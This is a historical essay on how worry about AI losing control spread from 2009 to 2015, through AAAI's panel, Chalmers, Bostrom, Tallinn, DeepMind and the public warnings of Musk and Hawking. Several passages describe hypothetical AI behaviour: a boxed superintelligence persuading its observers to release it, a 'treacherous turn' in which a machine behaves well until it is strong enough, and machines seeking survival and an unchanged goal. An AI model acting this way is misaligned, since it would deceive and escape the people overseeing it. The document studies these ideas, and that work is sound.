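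Further on, readers learned that the same scientists "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". They worried that criminals might use a synthetic voice to impersonate someone or mine personal information from phones, that robots able to kill on their own already existed or soon would, and that machines would take jobs. Mitchell said he had arrived very optimistic, thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting had made him want to speak out. He was particularly concerned about the amount of data that companies and others collect about people's lives.

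So the headline fits the panel's views badly, and the article's opening is hard to reconcile with the interim report, in which AI researchers consider their progress slow. However, Markoff covers some points that the chairs left out of what they later published. These are unemployment, limits on research, and the idea, which he reports after talking to Horvitz, that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory.

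Readers of the front-page story came away with opposite impressions. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, wrote on his blog that it read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Another blogger concluded from the same article, in *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), that the panel had avoided superhuman AI and did not sound very interesting. He changed his mind two weeks later after reading AAAI's charge to the panel, writing, "They're taking this seriously."

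### The missing rationale

Horvitz and Selman had proposed sharing the rationale for scientists' comfort, but the interim report contains little of that rationale. The 2012 reprint, in the Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, still stated that the final report had not appeared. A reader on the LessWrong forum complained that he could find nothing from the panel that justified its position.

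Another member of the forum emailed McAllester, whose group had given the advice, to ask whether anyone had made progress in sharing the rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording. He personally thought that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

McAllester had told Fortnow much the same in July 2009. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Then a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do so again. He would not commit to a date but said this could happen within a couple of decades and definitely would happen eventually. A reader of the interim report could not have known that the chair of the relevant group disagreed with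 its "overall skepticism", though the phrase may well have described most of the panel. Horvitz himself was less certain than the report suggests. In an interview he compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, but when asked whether the singularity was therefore ridiculous, he said he had "mixed feelings".

Fortnow rejected McAllester's forecast because he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can do. One of his readers tried to prove that a computer cannot design one more capable than itself, as Good's machine was supposed to do. The reader argued that a computer able to design a second could also simulate it, so the second could do nothing that the first could not. The reader then realized that the proof fails because it ignores time. A person could in principle carry out every step of a computer's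 calculation by hand, but not within a lifetime.

Bill Hibbard, who was not on the panel, objected to its advice on outreach in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010). He grouped the panel with Kurzweil and Lanier as voices that were wrongly calming the public. The 2012 reprint came with two replies. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the panel's report reflected disappointment that a breakthrough had not come, and warned that one might still come fairly soon. He named deep learning, which trains layered networks loosely modelled on the brain's cortex, as a promising example. Vinge was relaxed, although in 1993 he had written of a change beyond any hope of control. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity. By 2015 Selman was describing a change of opinion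 among his colleagues.

### Chalmers sets out the argument

Unlike the panel's report, David Chalmers's 2010 paper sets out its argument in numbered steps, so an opponent has to say which step fails. Its three main premises are that people will build AI of at least human level, that they will soon extend it to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this more intelligent AI will lead to superintelligence. The third premise combines Good's argument with the proportionality thesis, which Thorstad later attacked.

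Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

The second premise depends on how people build the first such AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at it. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. A program that learns doesn't have this limit, because its makers can improve the learning method or extend the training.

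Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version requires only that some ability, such as programming, can be used to increase itself, and that other abilities rise with it. He admits that it is an open question whether skill at programming would bring skill at science, war or politics. That question matters a great deal to anyone worried about machines taking control.

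Most of the panel doubted that researchers would soon know how to start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to start one. He had raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who thought the American government would not block such research because a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge had expressed a similar view in 1993.

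Chalmers relates the danger to an old dispute in philosophy. David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could have any values, while Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, superintelligent machines should be benign. Chalmers leans towards Hume. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks indifference is dangerous enough, because people can't expect to survive in the long run if a machine values scientific progress but not human existence.

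Chalmers considered several precautions. Designers could give the first machines a strong aversion to building successors, so that people would have time to study each generation. They could also confine early machines to a simulated world. But the simulation would be useful only if people observed it, and a superintelligence might talk its observers into releasing it, as Yudkowsky had done in his games. Designers would therefore also have to keep out any information about people that could help it persuade them. If the machines turned out badly, Chalmers would slow the simulation down rather than switch it off, because he thought switching off conscious beings would be a form of genocide. He did not expect any of these precautions to contain a superintelligence for long, and he conceded that competition might lead developers to skip them.

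Chalmers's paper drew twenty-six responses in a symposium, and he replied to them in 2012. One response, by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, raised an objection from the theory of computation. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. If so, McDermott argued, a self-improving machine will keep meeting problems that it cannot solve in a reasonable time. Muehlhauser (2012), then head of the Singularity Institute, accepted that this belief is probably true but said that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that vastly outperforms humans. People face the same hard problems, so any limit these problems place on machines may still be far above human level.

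### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's date of 2045 in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT's Technology Review in October 2011. Like Lanier, they saw software as the obstacle. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought researchers could write the software only by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and that all three were unlikely by 2045.

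Their main reason was the *complexity brake*, their term for the way progress in understanding a natural system gets harder as scientists go deeper, because each step requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast the brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular task, with a computer full of identical transistors. The brake also applies to Hanson's proposal to copy a brain, since a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave.

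In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) answered that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. Allen's only citation was to a 2001 essay, and Kurzweil said he had written the book to address these criticisms, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. He also argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which holds far too little information to specify every connection separately. That is a good reply to the claim that every structure is unique, but a short genome does not make the brain easy to understand, because turning that genome into a mind takes a growing body and years of experience.

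AI Impacts found the argument inconclusive without comparable measures of progress, because a field can move slowly, have far to go, and still reach its goal by a given date. Chalmers's evolutionary argument points to a bigger gap in Allen and Greaves's case. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, so a learning program might do the same, and Allen and Greaves offered much less evidence against this route than against deciphering the brain. They were also arguing only about timing, since they supposed that a singularity might one day occur but thought it would be "a very long time coming", as quoted in *Existential risk from AI*.

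### Researchers answer for themselves

In 2011 and 2012 a member of LessWrong emailed AI researchers a list of questions and posted their answers. Unlike the panel, he asked each of them directly about human extinction. His questions defined "badly done" AI as a system that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. One set of interviews has answers from Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories, Tim Finin of the University of Maryland, and Pat Hayes, known for his work on common-sense reasoning.

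| Question | Rohrer | Finin | Hayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the chance of human-level AI reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 2032, 2052, 2072 | In 20, 100 and 200 years | Not answerable |
| How likely is human extinction as a result of badly done AI? | Under 1% | 0.1% | Zero |
| How likely is human-level AI to make itself massively superhuman within five years? | Under 1% | 1% | Zero |

None of the three thought that proving AI friendly needed to come first or deserved more money. The figures are weak evidence, and Rohrer called some of his own "wild-ass guesses", but they show that a researcher could give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052 and still see almost no danger in it.

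Hayes gave the fullest reasons. He said that learning makes a person or a machine better informed, not more intelligent, and that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. He also said that a superintelligent machine would have no feelings towards people or lust for power unless someone built them in. He pictured such a machine as an unworldly scholar who thinks about whatever people ask him and has no wish to change anything.

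A machine that only answers questions might well be safe. But Omohundro's chess robot was meant to show that a machine could be dangerous without feelings or a lust for power. Hayes's answer therefore depends on everyone building only question-answering machines, and Bostrom had warned in 2008 that even those might not be safe.

Eleven other researchers either declined to answer or did not want their answers published, and the interviewer posted their replies without names. One said that he might be more forthcoming in private in a bar. Another considered the idea of a "provably friendly" system meaningless. A third argued against a sudden takeoff on the grounds that a great many human-level minds had worked on AI for a long time without building even one, so a human-level machine might have no better luck at improving itself. This is a good argument against a sudden takeoff by a single machine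 that works at human speed, but it is weaker if the machine is much faster or easy to copy. Chalmers notes that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers as early as 1985.

### A study for a hundred years

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces his new project to the AAAI panel, which had raised more questions than one group could easily settle. He wanted the programme to last a century, and he approached Stanford University early in 2014 because he thought a university would be the most stable host. Stanford agreed in June. A standing committee would appoint a panel every five years to report on how AI was affecting people and society, and the first report came out in 2016.

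The memo lists loss of control as one of eighteen topics, which range from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. In 2009 the panel had wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. Now Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

He still expected the harm from slow adoption of useful AI, in lost lives as well as money, to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced. He also listed as a separate topic the risk that premature anxiety might slow or shut down valuable research. But he wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and thought that studies could do this by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely.

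## How the concern reached founders and physicists, 2010 to mid-2014

While Horvitz was planning a century-long study, the fear of losing control of AI was spreading mainly outside his profession. Between about 2009 and the summer of 2014, a founding engineer of Skype, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, Elon Musk and several eminent physicists came to share this fear. Most of them were one or two acquaintances away from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The evidence for these links is uneven, because many of the best-known stories come from interviews given years later.

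### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype and the file-sharing service Kazaa, came across Yudkowsky's essays in the late 2000s, when he had money and no settled plans. By his own account, he wrote to Yudkowsky, talked with him for several hours in a café near San Francisco, and soon began giving money to the Singularity Institute.

Another person's memory of the period fits this recollection. Nathan Labenz interviewed Tallinn in 2018 at a conference of Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Labenz remembered a Singularity Summit about eight years earlier, at which Tallinn said he had finished with Skype and was in the unusual position of having to figure out what to do next.

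Jaan Tallinn decided to pay for research and to found institutes. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge, describes him as a co-founder of both the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, and as a former investor in and director of DeepMind. When a forum post claimed that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn replied that he had not taken part in the first round of investment. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

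Tallinn continued to fund this work for years. Fortune (2020) describes a donation that helped Faculty, a British AI company, hire several experts in AI safety. Tallinn reasoned that methods for making current AI easier to understand might also reveal the intentions of a machine more intelligent than people. Sympathisers with Joy's earlier call for relinquishment had no work of this kind to fund.

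### DeepMind's founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* that all three had a connection to Yudkowsky.

Legg's concern is the best documented, because he stated it in writing at the time. In 2011 he answered questions that a LessWrong member was sending to AI researchers. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered disease a close second, and gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he suggested maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Rohrer, Finin and Hayes had all put that chance at 1% or less. Legg was far more worried than they were, and he was also trying to build human-level AI. He may have done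 so partly because, as he had commented in 2008, he doubted that a group that did not finish first would affect the outcome.

Accounts of how DeepMind's founders met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, differ in emphasis. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the August 2010 Singularity Summit, which Thiel funded, and his lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel. Metz and colleagues write that Yudkowsky introduced the two men at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house, where there was a chessboard in the living room. Hassabis, who had once been the second-best chess player in the world for his age, told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for a year and knew Thiel loved chess.

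The two versions are compatible, since the party could have been around the time of the Summit. Hassabis spoke to the New York Times but refused to be interviewed by Hodson, most of whose twenty-five sources were anonymous. The talk is not in doubt. DeepMind's page for a podcast interview, *Demis Hassabis*, lists it by title. In both accounts, Thiel invested £1.4 million, out of about £2 million that Hodson says the company raised.

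It is less clear that this meeting spread any fear of AI. In Hodson's account, the talk was about method. Hassabis rejected both writing out the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's wiring, and proposed to imitate the brain's general ways of processing information, such as replaying experiences during sleep. Thiel had told the previous year's Summit that his biggest fear was a singularity that took too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He funded people who feared superintelligence and people who wanted to build it, and the DeepMind founders belonged to both groups.

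### Hassabis and Musk

About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund, which had also invested in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis toured the SpaceX headquarters and had lunch there with Musk, who explained that he planned to colonise Mars so that people could escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them there. Musk had not thought of this and was speechless. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

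Maureen Dowd had already told a version of the story in Vanity Fair in 2017, but that was about five years after the lunch, and by then both men had reasons to like it, because it presents Hassabis as the responsible builder and Musk as an investor with no interest in profit. But there is earlier evidence for Musk's motive from June 2014, when he told CNBC that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on them because he thought the outcome might be dangerous.

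Sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he helped found in 2015, offers only indirect evidence on the matter. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk told the jury AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page. According to AI Directory, a secondary source, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" in the company's early years. This makes it more plausible that Hassabis had made an impression on Musk, but it does not confirm what either man said over lunch in 2012.

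If the story is roughly right, the most famous of the later warnings began with a remark by Hassabis, who was himself working to build AGI. He was hardly trying to discourage investment, and his warning seems to have attracted it.

### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues attribute his change of mind to the price of hiring researchers. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students showed that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. It got about 15% of images wrong in the main annual contest, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Hinton and his students then invited companies to bid for them. DeepMind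 soon dropped out, Microsoft gave up later, and Google won with a bid of $44 million for the three of them. A small company could not expect to keep its staff when larger ones would pay that much.

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Its founders insisted that no one use its technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it produced. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept the conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in January 2014.

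Hodson adds that the two companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created. His source, a person familiar with the deal, considered the contract legally solid. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it.

If these accounts are accurate, this was the first time a large company had accepted a restriction of this kind on AGI. The founders gave up money for it, which shows how seriously they took the danger. It is less clear how much the board could do. DeepMind never published the members' names, and another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it, which is odd for an independent body. Metz and colleagues report that it first met on 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Its strongest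 power applied only to AGI, which did not exist, so somebody would first have had to agree that DeepMind had built one.

Sources disagree even on simple facts about DeepMind and its sale. The Independent, in a profile from the week of the sale, gave the price as about £300 million, or roughly $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million, and Metz and colleagues give $650 million. The newspaper also said DeepMind started in 2012, whereas Hodson dates its founding to 15 November 2010. A report from the time is not always more accurate than a later one, especially about a company with a reputation for secrecy.

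### Institutes in Cambridge and Boston

Tallinn also brought the subject to Cambridge University. The philosopher Huw Price wrote in the New York Times in January 2013 that he had shared a taxi with Tallinn at a conference in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told him that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was surprised to hear this from someone so level-headed who knew so much about software. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, whose 2003 book had focused more on biology, and in 2012 the three men founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price wrote this account within two years of the taxi ride, so it is better evidence than most of the stories about DeepMind.

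The centre was still only a proposal in November 2012, when the Huffington Post ran a headline saying that the group wanted "to examine evil computers". The headline missed Omohundro and Yudkowsky's argument that a machine could be dangerous without being evil. But the involvement of a Cambridge professor and a former president of the Royal Society made the subject harder to dismiss than it had been when Kurzweil's admirers filled a hotel ballroom. Stephen Hawking, who also worked at Cambridge, became one of the centre's advisers.

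The Future of Life Institute followed in the Boston area in 2014. Its founders included Tallinn and Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and it held its first public event there in May. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, notes that the institute's founders and scientific advisers included well-known scientists, AI engineers and heads of large companies. Like the Cambridge centre, the institute at first studied many dangers, but by 2015 it described human-level AI as its current focus. It also set out to persuade people, which the Oxford and Cambridge centres did mostly through research.

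The public record includes the institutes' founding dates and the founders' names, but not what the founders said to each other beforehand. This gap matters in Tegmark's case because he seems to be the main link between the institutes and the physicists who warned the public in 2014.

### Barrat's book and an article about a film

Most of the argument was still on websites and in academic collections in 2013, when James Barrat, an American documentary film-maker, published *Our Final Invention*. The title adapts Good's remark that people need never invent anything else. Barrat interviewed Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Kurzweil and others, and he dramatised the problem of confining an AI with a story about one that tries to escape its laboratory. He added little to the argument but made it accessible to general readers.

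He also found that Good had later changed his mind, which historians of the subject had missed. In an unpublished autobiographical note from 1998, Good recalled the hopeful first sentence of his 1965 paper, about what human survival depended on, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Kurzweil's admirers celebrated Good's earlier argument, but two years before Joy's essay, Good's own view was already closer to Joy's.

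The subject reached a much larger audience in April 2014. *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher who uploads his mind to a computer, had just opened in American cinemas. Hawking, Tegmark, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Frank Wilczek and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley, published an article in the Huffington Post on 19 April, and a version appeared in the Independent on 1 May. The film gave editors a reason to run the article and gave the four something to argue against. They warned that people would dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", which they thought was "potentially our worst mistake ever".

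Their argument is short:

1. Self-driving cars, digital assistants and a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* are early results of a race that huge investments are speeding up.
2. No physical law prevents matter from being arranged in ways that compute better than a human brain.
3. A machine beyond human level could improve itself repeatedly, as Good had suggested, and might outwit markets, researchers and political leaders.
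4. In the short term the effects of AI depend on who controls it, but in the long term they depend on whether anyone can control it at all.
5. Very few people are working on this, so more should.

The second step sounds the most like physics, and it establishes only that superintelligence is possible. Physicists had as good grounds as anyone in the debate for saying so, but most of the sceptics on the AAAI panel had already agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. Omohundro had explained why a machine might resist control, but the article does not.

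The four illustrated the last step by imagining that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that people would not simply tell it to call when it got here. The comparison works as an argument for preparing early, but it assumes that superintelligent AI will arrive, and a critic could object that there is no evidence of this comparable to the aliens' message.

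Russell added the most to the article's standing, although few readers can have noticed. He and Peter Norvig of Google had written the most widely used AI textbook. In its first edition, in 1995, they asked what would happen if the field succeeded, and in the third, published at the end of 2009, they discussed both Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and Omohundro's argument. Russell had also raised the danger during a panel at the main international AI conference in 2013. But newspapers presented the article largely as a warning from Hawking, and the Independent's headline named only him. This helped the article spread but also made it easier to dismiss, because an AI researcher who disagreed could point out that Hawking was a cosmologist.

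### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

In July 2014 Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set out the whole case at book length. Chalmers had put Good's argument into numbered premises and treated the dangers more briefly. Bostrom spent most of his book on what would happen after the explosion. In outline, he argued as follows:

1. Several routes lead to superintelligence, including AI, brain emulation and biological enhancement, so people will probably get there unless something stops them.
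2. The last stretch, from human level to far beyond it, may take days or months instead of decades.
3. The first project to make a fast transition could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world before anyone caught up.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*. It makes precise the view of values that Chalmers took from Hume.
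5. Machines with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as survival, resources and an unchanged goal. This is Omohundro's argument in a more general form, which Bostrom called *instrumental convergence*.
6. A superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would therefore probably destroy humanity, or take away its future, in the ordinary course of pursuing that goal.
7. Since nobody could correct such a machine afterwards, its makers have to solve the control problem beforehand.

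Bostrom gave the second step a simple mathematical form. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the *optimisation power* applied to it, meaning the amount of skilled effort, divided by its *recalcitrance*, meaning how hard it is to improve:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose the machine does most of the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, the machine's intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence grows faster still and in theory becomes infinite after a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's calculation of 1996. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel, and intelligence rises by the same amount every year instead of exploding.

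The formula helps clarify the disagreement, since Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's later objection are both claims about recalcitrance. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near human level, where a machine could gain a lot from more hardware or from reading the internet, and he judged a slow transition less likely than a faster one. But nobody had measured recalcitrance, and Bostrom had no way to measure it. The third step depends on his guess, unlike the fourth and fifth, because in a slow transition many projects would advance together, as Hanson had argued.

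The most original part of the book concerns testing. A cautious maker might confine an intelligent machine, watch it for years, and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom argued that a machine with bad goals would also behave well while it was weak, because its makers would shut it down or change it if it misbehaved. It would act on its real goals only once it was strong enough, in what he called a *treacherous turn*. If he was right, good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But the idea also makes his theory hard to test, since a harmless machine and a treacherous one would look the same until the treacherous one turned. Telling them apart would require a way to examine a machine's goals directly, which is roughly what Tallinn later hoped his donation would help people to do.

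#### Endorsements and reviews

Rees, Russell and Tegmark all praised the book on its cover, and a later edition carried a recommendation from Bill Gates. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August. It became a New York Times bestseller, which is remarkable for a dense work of philosophy with its own technical vocabulary. The cover endorsements are weaker evidence than they appear, because Rees and Tegmark had each co-founded one of the new institutes and Russell had just written an article with Tegmark.

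Many AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy, but Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, engaged with its arguments in a review for the journal Artificial Intelligence. He doubted that intelligence could increase without limit, or that great intelligence would make a machine all-powerful. He also thought Bostrom had exaggerated how hard it is to give a machine decent goals. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Davis proposed telling the machine to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable people, now dead, would have seriously objected to. He argued that a superintelligence that had read their writings should be able to determine what they would have objected to.

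Bostrom had already answered this in the book. He argues that the machine may understand perfectly well what its makers meant and still not act on it, because it pursues the goal they actually installed. To work, Davis's rule would have to be that goal. The disagreement is therefore about whether programmers can install a rule stated in terms of human judgement before the machine is clever enough to understand human judgement. In 2014 nobody knew how to do this, though nobody had shown that it was especially hard. Bostrom seems to have the better argument about what follows if they can't, but Davis was right that the book gives little evidence about how likely that is.

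Pueyo objected that Bostrom and the literature he drew on treated superintelligence as a technical problem when it was also a political one. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved the control problem and every machine faithfully serves the company that owns it. A company's retained earnings are what it produces minus wages, payments to investors, wear and tear, and taxes. Companies that retain more can grow faster, so competition favours those that drive down wages and the other deductions. Without laws to prevent it, wages fall to subsistence or to nothing. Dividends eventually fall too, because a company that pays its owners will lose to one that doesn't, so the rich have no more reason than anyone else to feel safe.

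Bostrom had suggested that in such a rich economy even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replied that a tiny share buys very little if food and land stay scarce and machines bid up their prices. This is close to Moravec's argument about robotic industries, which had alarmed Joy. Pueyo deliberately made the extreme assumption that governments would not intervene, but his example shows that a machine can do exactly what its owner wants and still leave most people with nothing. Bostrom says little about that in step seven of his argument.

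### Why the idea spread when it did

Bostrom's book was the clearest statement of the argument, but it came too late to explain most of this history. By then, Tallinn had been giving money for years, DeepMind had been bought with conditions attached, both new institutes existed, and the physicists had published their article. The book can explain much of what happened next, since it gave newcomers a single text to read and cite. Before it appeared, Tallinn had learned the argument from Yudkowsky's essays, and Omohundro's paper was cited in Russell's textbook.

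The progress of deep learning, the method behind Hinton's network, better explains the spread of concern, but only from 2012. Tallinn's meeting with Yudkowsky, the founding of DeepMind and Legg's answers all came earlier, when members of the AAAI panel were disappointed with their field. After 2012, visible progress made researchers more expensive to hire and pushed DeepMind into a sale. It also gave DeepMind's founders results to show. In late 2013 they described a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen image and beat a human expert at three of them. Larry Page saw a demonstration and wanted to buy the company. These developments made the question of when AI would arrive seem less remote, though they were not evidence that such programs would resist control.

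Progress in deep learning does not explain the alarm by itself, because the people who understood that progress best did not share it. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the field's three leading figures, all played the danger down in these years. Most of those who took it seriously had heard the argument from someone they knew.

Studies of the people who work on AI safety support the importance of such ties. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes overlapping groups, drawn from effective altruism and the study of existential risk, that have merged into one community. Its members find each other through web forums and careers advice, make forecasts, award prizes and fund research, and each activity strengthens the others. This community is much larger and richer than the one of 2012, but the pattern was already visible in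 Tallinn, who met Yudkowsky through his writing, helped to found two institutes, and held shares in a company that was trying to build AGI.

Other critics stress shared hopes more than shared acquaintances. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that a "techno-utopian" outlook had dominated their own field, the study of existential risk, and that it defined catastrophe partly as the loss of a splendid technological future. In *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker criticizes Silicon Valley's beliefs about the future more harshly. In a review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) notes that Becker begins with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality. This criticism fits Thiel and the early Singularity Institute well, but it fits Price and Rees much less well, and each of them did as much as Thiel to make concern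 about the danger respectable.

Personal ties probably explain who became concerned, and in what order, better than either of the other causes. This does not show that the concern was mistaken, since people also learn true things from their friends. But many of the people on a list of famous names from 2014 had persuaded one another, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Russell is the most important exception, having raised the question in his 1995 textbook, five years before Yudkowsky founded his institute and before most of the others had thought about it.

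## The public warnings and open letters, 2014 to 2017

Between August 2014 and March 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Steve Wozniak each warned publicly about machines more intelligent than people. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in new technology companies, and Wozniak had co-founded Apple. Reporters often quoted such warnings together, although the speakers differed a good deal in how bad an outcome they described and in what, if anything, they asked people to do.

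| Date | Speaker and venue | Words | Reason given | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2014 | Musk, on Twitter | "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." | None, but he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Great care |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, at a conference at MIT | "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." | People who are sure they can control it will turn out to be wrong | Perhaps national and international regulation |
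| 2 December 2014 | Hawking, in a BBC interview | "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" | It would redesign itself ever faster, and slowly evolving humans could not compete | None |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, answering questions on Reddit | "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." | A few decades after machines take over many jobs, they will be intelligent enough to be a concern | None on superintelligence; he wanted people to manage the earlier stage well |
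| February and March 2015 | Altman, in two posts on his blog | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | A machine pursuing almost any goal could use resources that people need | Government regulation, technical safeguards and money for safety research |
| March 2015 | Wozniak, in the Australian Financial Review | "the future is scary and very bad for people" | Machines will think faster than people and remove them from running companies | None; he still wanted technology to advance |

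### Extinction, lost control or concern

*Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints a second message that Musk posted on 3 August, in which he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but added that it was increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software, so Musk was imagining that people might start a superintelligence and then no longer be needed. He gave no argument of his own, but he had been reading other people's arguments, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* notes that he also recommended James Barrat's book.

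At a conference for the hundredth anniversary of MIT's aeronautics department, Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon, Live Science's *Elon Musk* reports. An audience member had asked whether he planned to go into AI himself. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he guessed that AI is probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight. He then mentioned stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

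Musk's comparison of AI developers to a man summoning a demon partly fits the control problem, since the man is too confident that he can control what he summons. But a demon is malevolent, and Omohundro and Bostrom had argued that a machine could be dangerous without malice. The image also distracted from regulation, the only practical step Musk had proposed. The Daily Dot, for example, ended its report with a joke telling readers to get out their cursed amulets and hooded robes.

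In Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), a report from the news agency AFP, Hawking first said that the primitive forms of AI already in use had proved very useful. He was demonstrating one of the benefits that day, new Intel software that used predictive text to help him write faster. After his best-known sentence, about the end of the human race, he said that people "couldn't compete and would be superseded". This could mean that they would die out, or only that they would no longer be the most capable beings on Earth.

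Hawking combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with the point that humans evolve slowly. That point is weaker than it sounds, because people have become far more capable over the past few centuries with much the same brains. His argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a machine could keep redesigning itself faster and faster, which he did not defend. He suggested no remedy, though in the same interview he asked internet companies to do more against criminals and terrorists.

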